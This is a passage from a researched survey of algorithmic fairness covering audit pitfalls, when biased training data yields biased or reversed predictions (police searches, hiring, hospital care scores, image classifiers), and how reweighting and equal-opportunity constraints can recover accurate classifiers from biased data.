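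Adding race and sex to the model corrected the estimates, but US lending law forbids lenders to use them this way. Coots and colleagues calculated that if a lender used the corrected model, approval rates would fall by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and rise by 1.5 points for women, and Black borrowers would pay 0.8 points more interest on average. Auditors using different reasonable tests could disagree about this model. One who wanted equal approval rates might regard it as worse for Black applicants, while one who wanted prices to match risk would regard it as fairer.

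The profit test can also miss discrimination in who gets a loan. If a lender rejected half of its Black applicants at random and offered the rest fair terms, profits would be equal across groups and the test would detect no bias. Repayment is fairly solid evidence, but it is available only for people who got a loan.

### Where output tests can fail

Any measure that involves errors depends on the accuracy of the labels in the test data. Suppose the two groups in the shortlist example are equally able, with 500 people in each who could do the job, but managers' ratings wrongly mark half of those in group B as unqualified. The auditor still sees the table above, with 250 qualified people in group B and a true positive rate of 80% for both groups. But the model shortlisted only 250 people from group B, so its real true positive rate among the 500 who could do the job is at most 50%. The system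 would pass a test of equal opportunity because the test data contain the same label bias as the training data.

Chouldechova raises this problem about COMPAS. The records show only who was caught reoffending, and police never identify many offenders. According to the FBI, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, the recorded base rates of 51% and 39% are wrong by different amounts, and so are the error rates that both sides argued over.

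Small groups also make bias hard to measure precisely. In the shortlist, group B has 250 qualified applicants, so the margin of error on its true positive rate of 80% is about 5 percentage points either way. With 25 qualified applicants it would be about 16 points, and the auditor could not tell a fair system from one that rejected a third of them. Measuring a difference in selection rates to within 2 points takes about 4,800 people in each group when the rates are near 50%. Few employers have that many applicants for one kind of job, and the groups are even smaller if the auditor looks separately at, say, older Black women. One advantage of name-swapping is that the experimenter can make up as many applicants as the budget allows.

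Finally, the auditor has to know which group each person belongs to. US law bars most lenders from recording this information outside mortgages, so Coots and colleagues estimated it. They used a standard method to calculate the probability that each borrower belonged to each racial group from surname and address, and they estimated sex from first names. Mistakes in such estimates can hide a gap. If two groups are equal in size and the method assigns a random fifth of each to the other, a real difference of 10 points will look like 6.

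Invented applicants do not entirely solve this, because the model has to detect the cue to an applicant's group. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in profiles that contained names, memberships and, for some groups, languages. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. If an audit with those profiles found no bias against Native Americans, that might be because the models often failed to identify them.

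## When biased data produces biased outputs, and when it does not

An audit can establish that a system's outputs are biased without revealing why. The usual explanation, "bias in, bias out", compresses an argument:

1. The people who made past decisions were prejudiced against some group.
2. Their decisions shaped the training data.
3. A model reproduces the patterns in its training data.
4. Therefore the model will be prejudiced against the same group.

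*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) applies this reasoning to data that records prejudiced decisions and to data from a skewed sample, and concludes that the system will reproduce the bias in either case. But the first three statements can be true and the fourth false, because prejudice sometimes creates a pattern in the data that favours its victims.

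### Copying past decisions

The argument is strongest when the label is itself a past decision. In the 1980s, a British medical school developed a program to sort applications, using its admission files from earlier years as training data. Admissions staff in those years were apparently biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program copied their bias. The British Medical Journal remarked that it was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". The label was whether an applicant had been admitted, which depended partly on prejudice, so a more accurate program would have copied the prejudice more closely.

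How much of the prejudice in its training data a model reproduces depends on whether its inputs reveal who belongs to the group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) measured this with 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then created a prejudice by raising men's scores and lowering women's by b points on average. They converted the essays, CVs, letters and transcripts into lists of numbers, left out the applicant's gender, and trained a model to predict the altered scores. To test the model, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues.

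They show that the average difference between the model's scores for the two versions is

bias = baseline + 2b × [ P(man | male version) − P(man | female version) ]

The baseline is the difference that would remain if the scores were unaltered. The bracketed term measures how strongly the features reveal gender. At 0, none of the added prejudice reaches the predictions, and at 1, all of it does. Here it was 0.91, so a two-point gap in the labels added about 1.8 points to the gap in the predictions. When b reached 2.5, almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants, and the average true score of that fifth had also fallen.

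Even after the obvious cues were deleted, a model given one man and one woman at random could tell which was which 81% of the time, compared with 99.6% before. The formula assumes that the prejudice is equally strong against all women, but real evaluators may be harsher on some women than on others.

### Police searches and bias reversal

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) describes a common situation in which the argument fails. Police officers decide which pedestrians to search for contraband. A programmer uses the results to train a model that predicts who is carrying it, and the police then search the people the model rates as risky.

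Three conditions matter in police search data. The labels are selective because nobody learns what an unsearched person was carrying. The officers are prejudiced against Black pedestrians and search them on weaker suspicion. The officers also act on signs that the data doesn't record, such as how a person behaved before the stop.

Write Y = 1 if a person has contraband, X for the recorded features, U for the signs that only the officer sees, and R = 1 if the person is Black (R = 0 if white). An officer gains 1 from finding contraband, pays a cost c for each search, and gets an extra payoff τ from searching a Black person. A search is worthwhile when

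E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the chance of contraband, given everything the officer can see. The size of τ measures the prejudice. If c is 0.20 and τ is 0.15, the officer searches white pedestrians once the chance of contraband reaches 20%, and Black pedestrians once it reaches 5%.

Suppose a set of pedestrians have identical records. They are the same age and build, and were stopped at the same time and place. Half have a 30% chance of carrying contraband and half have a 10% chance, so the true rate is 20%. This rate is the same for Black and white pedestrians. Officers can tell the two halves apart by behaviour, but the programmer can't.

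Officers search only the riskier half of the white pedestrians and find contraband on 30% of those they search. They search every Black pedestrian and find contraband on 20%, which is the true rate. A model that learns from these results rates white pedestrians as riskier, although the two groups are exactly alike. If the police then searched everyone with a rating above 25%, they would search all the white pedestrians with this record and none of the Black ones.

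Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and their proof follows the same steps. Let μ be the true rate among people of one race with the same record, and let U* be the amount by which the officer's estimate for a particular person differs from μ. The officer searches when U* is at least T = c − τR − μ, so

rate in the data = μ + E[ U* | U* ≥ T ]

More prejudice lowers T for Black pedestrians. This brings lower-risk people into the average, so the last term falls or stays the same. In the example, μ is 0.20 and U* is either +0.10 or −0.10. For white pedestrians, T is 0, so only people with U* = +0.10 enter the data and the rate is 0.30. For Black pedestrians, T is −0.15, so everyone enters the data, the last term averages to zero, and the rate is 0.20.

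The theorem compares more prejudiced officers with less prejudiced ones. It does not show that the resulting system is fair, and Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether it is. If the officers in the example had no prejudice, the model would rate both groups at 30%.

The result also depends on what the programmer asks the model to predict. The officers behave identically in every row of this table.

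| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people the officers searched | 30% | 20% |
| Whether the officers searched the person | 50% | 100% |
| Contraband found, counting unsearched people as innocent | 15% | 20% |
| (True rate of contraband) | (20%) | (20%) |

A model trained to predict whether officers will search someone inherits the officers' prejudice, as the medical school's program did. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring systems commonly use the human decision as the label. Counting unsearched people as innocent also makes Black pedestrians look riskier, because some of the white pedestrians officers never searched were carrying contraband. Rambachan and Roth say some medical applications fill in missing outcomes this way.

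Prejudiced officers produce more labels for the group they dislike, whereas prejudiced employers or lenders produce fewer. Prejudice in hiring or lending can also lead to a model that favours the group it was directed against. Suppose that, in each racial group, applicants with identical CVs fall into three equal sets, with a 40%, 60% or 80% chance of doing the job well, and that a manager can tell them apart at interview. The manager hires white applicants with a chance above 50% and Black applicants with a chance above 70%. Among those hired, 70% of white employees and 80% of Black employees do well, so a model trained on their performance rates Black applicants higher. The true average for each group is 60%, so the model's statistical error is larger for Black applicants (20 points, against 10 for white applicants), but it favours them. Similarly, if a college lowers its admissions bar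 for a group, a model trained on its students' performance rates applicants from that group lower.

Random mistakes by the officers do not undo the reversal, provided they are unrelated to what people are carrying. Removing race from the features might undo it. If the other features reveal race perfectly, nothing changes, but if they reveal it only in part, the gap between the groups can move either way. Reversal also requires that the decision-makers knew something that the data lacks. The loan officers described earlier, who set a higher income threshold for group B, relied on income, which the bank had on file. Their prejudice means the data has no repayment records for the group B applicants rejected under the higher threshold, but it does not distort the repayment rates of the people who received loans.

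### A test on stop-and-frisk records

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York's stop-and-frisk programme, under which police stopped pedestrians more than 4 million times between 2008 and 2013 and searched over 350,000 of them. They kept only the stops that led to a search and divided these at random into two parts. They used the first part to build a formula for the chance of finding contraband, based on the recorded features, race and the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then withheld the stated reason from the later models so that it could stand in for the officer's private knowledge.

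In the second part, they "undid" the searches of people whose estimated chance fell below a threshold, which was lower for African Americans than for white people. They adjusted the two thresholds so that half of the searches always remained, while the African American share of those searches rose from 80% to 95%. Then they trained the three kinds of model on the resulting data. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model that predicted contraband among searched people placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more.

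The prejudice was simulated, but the people and the contraband were real, and every record was of someone the police had actually chosen to search. The theory assumes an ideal predictor with unlimited data and officers who simply prefer to search one group. Rambachan and Roth say the conclusions might differ if officers relied on stereotypes or judged one group less precisely.

The most important assumption is that officers record the outcome of each search without bias. If they instead ignored a third of the contraband they found on white pedestrians, the recorded rate for that group would fall from 30% to 20%, and the reversal would disappear. If they ignored half, the rate would fall to 15%, and the model would rate Black pedestrians as riskier. Others could at least check the physical result of a search. Arrest records have the label bias described earlier and offer no such check, so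 it would be rash to expect reversal in predictions of reoffending.

The effects of selection are also hard to undo afterwards. In the search example, at least 15% of white pedestrians had contraband, but the share could be as high as 65% if every unsearched person had some. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) faces the same problem when judging whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions. If the decision-maker saw information that is missing from the data, the paper's method gives only a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming, among other things, that people with the same record are alike whether or not they have a label, which is false in the search example.

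Profit also won't reliably lead firms to the kind of model that reverses prejudice. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a firm that predicts who is qualified, using data only on the applicants it accepted, with one that predicts whom the old decision-maker would have accepted. The first firm is more successful when past prejudice was mild, but the second does better once prejudice exceeds a certain level.

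### Outputs more skewed than the data

A model's outputs can be more biased than its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) traces the term to a 2017 study by Zhao and colleagues, who trained models to name both the activity in a photograph and the sex of the person doing it. In the imSitu photographs they used, women appeared cooking twice as often as men. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trained models predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

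This can happen without any error in the data. Suppose two-thirds of the cooks are women and a quarter of the pictures hide the cook's face. A model that has to name one sex will be right most often if it answers "woman" whenever the face is hidden. Even if it is right about all the other pictures, it will label 75% of the cooks as women. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) describes this cause, in which the overall proportions predict the answer better than the features do, and a second one. With too little data, some common training methods give too much weight to weakly predictive features. If more of these features point towards one answer than the other, the model gives that answer too often, even when both are equally common in the data.

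Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They needed groups with no inherent connection to the classes, so they turned some pictures into negatives. In one version, negatives made up 80% of one class and 20% of the other. A model that ignored the subject and checked only whether the picture was a negative would be right 80% of the time. But it would put every negative in the first class and every ordinary picture in the second, so an 80–20 split in the data would become 100–0 in the outputs.

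Hall and colleagues' models did something like this early in training, when amplification was strongest, and relied more on the subject of the picture as training went on. When they swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect negatives and the subject defined the group, the early outputs were less skewed than the data. They then blended two pictures, one showing the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. Amplification appeared mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class.

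Model size and the amount of training data also affected amplification. Very small models amplified bias because they could learn only the easy clue, and very large models also amplified it more than mid-sized ones did. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. The setting with the highest accuracy was close to, but not the same as, the one with the least amplification. All these results come from models that sort images into two categories, and the researchers do not claim that the findings apply to language models.

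In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reanalyzed ProPublica's published COMPAS dataset. Using three methods, they estimate that Black defendants received risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar defendants. They conclude that common models trained on this dataset make the racial bias worse. The estimates are causal only if the dataset includes every relevant difference between the groups. Because ProPublica compiled the dataset from scores and court records, the conclusion applies more to models trained on it than to how Northpointe built COMPAS.

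Researchers disagree about whether newer systems normally amplify bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models typically exaggerate the biases of the people who wrote their training text, and acquire some that were never in it, such as a preference for text by other language models. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a more mixed pattern in ten models tested on 27 effects each. The models amplified between 15% and 44% of the effects, depending on the model, and weakened or reversed some others. However, the paper compared the models with the real world rather than with their training data, so its results don't show at what stage a difference arose.

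Avoiding amplification is a low standard. The medical school's program could have met it by reproducing the old admission rates exactly, and still have shut out qualified women.

### Accurate records and the wrong target

A model can also give biased outputs when every entry in its data is correct. The best-documented case is a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the program's inputs and scores, along with later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

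The program did not use race, and it predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, as it was built to do. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need. Among patients at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' behaviour all contributed to Black patients getting less care than white patients.

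So the program's predictions were accurate for cost but biased for need. The bills correctly recorded spending and became a biased label only when the developer used them as a measure of health. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes much the same diagnosis, and adds that the program would have passed an ordinary validity check because cost is well measured.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the harm in two ways. First, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically enrolled group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, a widely quoted figure that real predictors may never reach. They also trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when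 the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was worse at identifying costly patients, since those it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

Human review corrected little of this. Doctors could decide whether to enrol patients with scores above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. Retraining the model to predict a mixture of health and cost was more effective, reducing the bias by 84% according to the trade publication HealthExec.

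### One model for groups that differ

Even with the right target, a single formula may suit one group better than another. For example, a career break might signal financial trouble in group A, where 20% of borrowers with a break default, but usually mean parental leave in group B, where only 10% do. If nine in ten borrowers with a break belong to group A, a model with no information about group will estimate a risk of about 19% for all of them. That is nearly right for group A but almost twice the true figure for group B. With equal numbers from each group, the estimate would be 15%, which is wrong for both. These errors can occur even when every record is accurate and, in the first case, when the proportions match the population exactly.

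In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) study this effect mathematically. They measure amplification by dividing the gap between two groups' errors when the groups share a model by the gap when each group has its own. For instance, if separate models have average errors of 4 and 5, and a shared model has errors of 4 and 8, the gap grows from 1 to 4 and the ratio is 4. Their theory predicts ratios above 1 in some conditions even when the groups are equal in size and there is no misleading correlation. Stopping training earlier, or penalising complicated formulas more heavily, can reduce the ratio. The theory covers simple linear models, and some causes of amplification may differ in modern neural networks.

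This can't explain every gap, since separate models barely helped in Blattner and Nelson's mortgage study.

Missing features can also bias a model's outputs. Isley and colleagues found that when they left the admissions scores unaltered, their model still favoured women by 0.64 points, with a margin of error of 0.56. The admissions officers apparently had no such bias, since their scores for men and women with similar qualifications did not differ significantly. The likely reason is that the numerical summaries of the applications omitted some relevant qualities that were more common among women, so the model used signs of gender to fill the gap. Isley and colleagues think missing information might also explain why an experimental hiring program at Amazon marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which most people blame on prejudice in the company's past hiring. The published details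 are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Balanced data and new populations

The obvious remedy for skewed data is to balance it. Wang and colleagues tested this on imSitu and on COCO, a collection of pictures with labelled objects. They measured how often a second program could correctly guess the sex of the person in a picture from the labels alone, and then from the model's outputs. If the program guesses better from the outputs, after adjusting for the model's ordinary mistakes, the model has amplified the link between sex and activity. They then discarded pictures from imSitu until every activity had as many men as women.

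Balancing made sex harder to guess from the labels, as intended. The second program's accuracy on them fell from 68% to 54%, close to chance. But its accuracy on the model's outputs barely changed, going from 77% to 75%. Amplification rose slightly, from 20.5 to 21.6 points, and on COCO it stayed about the same.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns from things in the pictures that nobody labelled. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, the model may treat a child as a sign of cooking. Since children appear more often with women across the collection, it will then predict cooking too often for women, even though equal numbers of men and women cook in the data. Balancing the collection fully would require balancing children, kitchens, clothes and everything else correlated with sex.

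The exact figures warrant caution, partly because the second program saw detailed scores from the model but only yes-or-no labels, and detailed scores can reveal more. Balancing also cut the training pictures from about 24,300 to 14,700 and made the model less accurate. And a model whose outputs reveal someone's sex does not necessarily treat that person badly. Still, the experiment shows that equal numbers in the label column do not make the outputs independent of sex.

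A model can also go wrong because people use it somewhere new. Subramonian and colleagues mention a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that worked only on images from certain hospitals. Suppose one hospital uses a portable scanner only for its sickest patients. A model trained on data that represents this hospital well could learn to treat the look of a portable image as a sign of pneumonia, which is useful there. At a second hospital that uses portable scanners for everybody, the model would raise false alarms throughout the hospital, and if that hospital mainly serves one ethnic group, most of the errors would fall on that group.

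### Which facts decide the outcome

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added different faults to seven well-known datasets to compare how much each fault mattered. In some runs they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and in others they kept the group but changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They tested every model on unaltered data and measured the gap between the groups' true positive rates. The table gives four of their results in percentage points. Its last column shows how often a model could tell a random member of one group from a random member of the other, using the remaining features.

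| Data and disadvantaged group | No added fault | Group removed | A fifth of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Group recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 93% |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 99.8% |
| Employment, ethnic minorities | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 68% |
| Reoffending, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 69% |

Removing most of a group from the training data usually made little difference, and even removing all of it often had no clear effect. False labels did much more harm, but mainly when the features made the group easy to recognise. When the group was hard to recognise, the model could not confine the false pattern to one group, and its performance often fell for both. This matches Isley and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the prejudice in the labels by how well the features reveal the group.

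Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overrated under-representation. Their conclusion is persuasive for datasets like these, where the features probably predict the outcome in much the same way for everyone. It would not hold for the borrowers with career breaks, since a model trained only on group A would be wrong about group B by a factor of two. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) argues that under-representation causes amplification in the automatic marking of work by pupils still learning English, because training that minimises the average error gives little weight to a small group. The "unaltered" test data in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments may also contain label bias, particularly in the arrest records.

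The size of a group in the data is therefore a poorer guide to how a model will treat it than what the label records and who has one. If a bank's loan officers disliked group B, a model that predicts their approvals will reproduce their bias. A model that predicts repayment among approved borrowers will tend to favour group B if the officers also relied on unrecorded interviews, unless collections staff recorded that group's late payments more harshly. If the officers used only facts on file, the repayment rates will be sound for the kinds of applicants the bank sometimes approved. The model will have no repayment data for the kinds of group B applicants the bank always refused, so its predictions for them will be guesses. Its errors will also depend on whether the same facts predict repayment in both groups and whether next year's applicants resemble the old ones. Two banks whose files have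 identical columns could need opposite corrections, and choosing the right one requires knowing how each bank's loan officers and collections staff worked.

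## Training fair classifiers on biased data

A bank that knows how its loan officers and collections staff worked can try to correct for their bias when it trains a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes such as "accept" and "reject". Developers can change the data before training, the objective during training or the decision threshold afterwards. All these methods make some statistic equal across groups, which can move the classifier's predictions closer to the truth or further from it, depending on how the data is biased.

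### Before, during and after training

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, intervene before training. Their example is a file of ten job applicants in which four of the five men got the job but only two of the five women. One of their methods, reweighting, leaves every label alone and makes some examples count for more than others. The documentation of Holistic AI, a software library, gives the weight of an example as

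weight = P_expected(group, label) / P_observed(group, label)

A group's expected share is the share of the file it would make up if sex and hiring were unrelated. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so the expected share of hired women is 30%. Their actual share is 20%, so each hired woman gets a weight of 1.5 (30% divided by 20%). By the same calculation, each rejected woman gets a weight of 0.67, each hired man 0.75 and each rejected man 2. With these weights, the hiring rate is 60% for both sexes, and the developer trains an ordinary classifier on the weighted data.

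Kamiran and Calders also tried changing some labels, duplicating or dropping examples, and deleting sex along with the features most closely related to it. Deleting sex alone did not always remove the discrimination, because proxies for it remained. They tested every classifier on unmodified data, so if the recorded labels are prejudiced, a classifier that corrects for the prejudice will seem less accurate.

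Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, change the objective during training. The developer asks for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that satisfy a fairness condition, such as demographic parity. Their algorithm, called exponentiated gradient, turns this into a search for the lowest value of

error + Σ λₖ × (violation of constraint k)

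where each λₖ is a penalty. It runs as follows:

1. Give every constraint the same penalty.
2. Train an ordinary classifier to minimise its errors plus the penalties.
3. Measure how far this classifier violates each constraint.
4. Increase the penalties on the constraints it violates most. Each penalty grows exponentially with the running total of past violations, so a persistent violation soon becomes expensive.
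5. Repeat until changing either the classifier or the penalties would gain almost nothing. The final system draws at random from the classifiers trained along the way.

Suppose the first classifier accepts 60% of men and 30% of women. After a few rounds, the method might subtract 0.2 from the error total for each woman accepted. If a woman has a 45% chance of success, accepting her adds 0.35 to the expected total (0.55 errors minus 0.2), while rejecting her adds 0.45, so the next classifier accepts her. Like reweighting, the method changes how much each example counts, but it sets the amounts from the classifier's own outputs and keeps adjusting them. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the method from yes-or-no decisions to problems with more than two classes.

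The third approach changes how a trained model's scores are turned into decisions. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro adjust the decision threshold for each group. Suppose a model accepts 80% of the qualified people in group A. It would accept 74% of the qualified people in group B with a threshold of 0.4 and 86% with a threshold of 0.3. The developer can bring group B's rate to 80% by accepting everyone in the group who scores above 0.4 and a random half of those who score between 0.3 and 0.4. This avoids retraining the model, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes. But two people in group B with the same score may get different answers, and the organisation has to know each person's group when it decides. Agarwal and colleagues' method needs the group only during training. They add that adjusting a finished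 model may not give the most accurate classifier that satisfies the fairness condition.

### How equal opportunity can make up for missing data

When training data is biased, a fairness condition may exclude a rule that fits the data well but fits reality badly. Fairness conditions usually seem to reduce accuracy, because a restricted search can't find a better answer than an unrestricted one. Blum and Stangl (2019) observe in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this reasoning applies only to accuracy on the data being searched.

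In their model, group B makes up a share r of the population and group A the rest. Each group has a best possible rule for predicting success from the features, and the two rules accept the same share of their groups. Each rule is wrong about a fraction η of people, because the features don't fully determine who will succeed. The data on group A is unbiased. In group B, each person who succeeded stays in the data with probability β and is otherwise missing. An employer's data could have this gap if capable members of group B tended to have better options elsewhere.

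Suppose there are 1,800 people in group B, the best rule accepts half of them, and η and β are both one third.

| Group B | Would succeed | Would fail | Successes in the data | Failures in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule accepts | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Best rule rejects | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

Of the 900 people whom the best rule accepts, 600 would succeed. But two thirds of those successes are missing from the data, so it shows 200 successes and 300 failures. Ordinary training makes 300 errors if it accepts these people and only 200 if it rejects them, so it rejects them. It also rejects everyone in the second row, so nobody in group B gets an offer.

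Reweighting corrects this by counting each recorded success in group B three times, or 1/β times in general. The first row then has 600 successes and 300 failures, and the second has 300 successes and 600 failures, so training recovers the best rule. The employer can work out the factor of three from group A, where successes and failures are equally common. Group B's file has 300 successes and 900 failures, and tripling the successes makes the numbers equal. This assumes that the two groups have the same true base rate.

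The other repair is to require equal opportunity on the biased data, without estimating β. This works partly because the best rule still meets the requirement. It accepts 200 of the 300 recorded successes in group B, or two thirds, the same proportion as in the complete data (600 of 900) and in group A. The missing people were a random selection of the successes, so omitting them does not change the true positive rate.

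Second, the classifier can no longer reject all of group B without adding errors in group A. Rejecting all of group B would give it a true positive rate of zero, so group A's rate would have to be zero too, and the classifier would have to reject everyone in both groups. Suppose group A has 5,400 people, and the best rule accepts 2,700 of them, of whom 1,800 succeed and 900 fail. Rejecting all of group B saves 100 errors on the biased data, but rejecting all of group A adds 900, so the best rule makes 800 fewer errors than rejecting everyone.

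Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best rule from this kind of under-representation whenever

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The first term is group A's share of the population multiplied by the surplus of successes over failures among the people the best rule accepts. The second term is the same quantity for group B in the biased data, which is negative when recorded failures outnumber recorded successes. In the example, group B is a quarter of the population, so the sum is 0.75 × 0.333 + 0.25 × (0.222 − 0.333), or about 0.222. Multiplying this by the 3,600 people the best rule accepts gives the margin of 800 errors.

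With r = 1/4, the worst case is β close to zero, where almost every success in group B is missing. The left side then approaches 3/4 × (1 − 2η) − η/4 = 3/4 − (7/4)η, which is positive if η is below 3/7, or about 43%. So if group B is a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than 43% of the time, equal opportunity recovers that rule however many of group B's successes are missing, as long as some remain.

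The condition can fail when group B is larger and outcomes are harder to predict. With groups of equal size, η = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the left side is 0.10 − 0.17 = −0.07. In that case, the classifier that satisfies equal opportunity with the fewest recorded errors rejects everyone in both groups, whereas ordinary training would have treated group A correctly.

A classifier could also differ from the best rule only partly, for example by rejecting some of group A and some of group B. Blum and Stangl show that any pair of rules satisfying equal opportunity can be simplified, without adding errors on the biased data, until both differ from the best rule in the same direction and by the same amount. The number of errors changes linearly with that amount, so the minimum must occur at the best rule, at rejecting everyone or at accepting everyone. The condition rules out rejecting everyone, and when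 the data is missing only successes, accepting everyone is always worse than the best rule.

### Which correction works for which fault

Blum and Stangl also consider label bias, in which each success in group B is recorded as a failure with probability ν. Their most general model combines label bias with missing data, and failures as well as successes can be missing.

| Correction | Successes missing | Successes recorded as failures | Both faults |
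|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works if (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0 | Works if (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0 | Works under the two conditions below |
| Equalized odds | Works under the same condition | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Works | Works | Can fail |
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails | Fails |

When both faults are present, write β₊ for the share of group B's successes that stay in the data and β₋ for the share of its failures. Equal opportunity then needs

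(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)) > 0

The first condition prevents the classifier from rejecting everyone, and the second prevents it from accepting everyone. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold for any amount of missing data and mislabelling that leaves some correctly labelled successes in the data.

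Equalized odds fails under label bias because it compares false positive rates between groups as well as true positive rates. For example, the best rule might make no mistakes and accept all 400 capable people in group B, while the training data wrongly lists 100 of them as failures. The rule then appears to have 100 false positives in group B and none in group A, so equalized odds excludes it. Equal opportunity compares only the acceptance rates of recorded successes. The rule accepts all of them in both groups, including the 300 in group B, so it meets this criterion.

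Demographic parity can fail even when the features predict success perfectly. If half of the 800 people in group B are capable and half of those capable people are removed from the data, the best rule accepts 200 of the remaining 600, or one third, while it accepts half of group A. To satisfy demographic parity on this data, the classifier would have to accept 100 incapable people from group B, reject capable people from group A, or do some of each. Blum and Stangl remark that their reweighting works here even though it also equalises success rates across groups. Reweighting equalises the rates in the labels before training finds the best rule, whereas demographic parity requires equal rates in the outputs on a sample that lacks some of the capable people.

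Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, seem to disagree, since they give conditions under which demographic parity does recover the best rule. But their proof assumes that the missing data doesn't affect acceptance rates. That could be reasonable for a bank that keeps rejected applications, because it can calculate acceptance rates for all applicants even if it lacks their outcomes, but not for an employer who has no record of the missing people.

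Reweighting can fail when two faults in the data offset each other. Suppose group B has 1,200 people, 300 of whom are capable, and the features identify those 300 perfectly. Group A has the same base rate of one quarter. The training data omits 600 of the 900 people in group B who are not capable, and it wrongly records 150 of the 300 capable people as failures. It therefore contains 600 people from group B and 150 successes, which is still one quarter. Because this rate matches group A's, reweighting changes nothing. In ordinary training, accepting the capable people and rejecting everyone in group B then tie exactly, with 150 errors each on the recorded labels.

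With slightly more mislabelling, the tie resolves in favour of the wrong decision. If 160 successes are recorded as failures, 140 recorded successes remain, and matching group A's base rate requires weighting each of them by only about 1.1. They then count as 153, which is still fewer than 160. Equal opportunity works in both cases because the best rule accepts every recorded success in each group, and a classifier that rejected all of group B would again have to reject all of group A.

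### How bias moves the threshold

Sharma and Deshpande explain these results more simply than the original proof does. Let q be the true chance that someone in group B with given features will succeed, and q̃ the chance that the biased data shows. Then

q̃ = (1 − ν)q / ((1 − c)q + c), where c = β₋/β₊

In the main example no labels are wrong and c is 3, so a true chance of 67% appears as 40% and one of 33% appears as 14%. The bias lowers everyone's apparent chance but keeps people in the same order, so the best rule can still be recovered from the biased data by using a lower threshold. A true chance of 50% corresponds to 25% in the data, and any threshold between 14% and 40% would separate the two sets of people correctly. Under Blum and Stangl's assumptions, requiring equal opportunity produces a suitable threshold even when c is unknown.

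This approach let Sharma and Deshpande prove that, in Blum and Stangl's original setting, the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relax some of the assumptions by letting the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, up to a ceiling, if the base rates are equal and the rule satisfies equal opportunity on the complete data. For populations without a clear gap between likely successes and likely failures, they let the classifier refer uncertain cases to a human. If it refers everyone whose chance of success is between 30% and 70%, the guarantee covers the remaining cases, but people may have to decide a large share of all cases.

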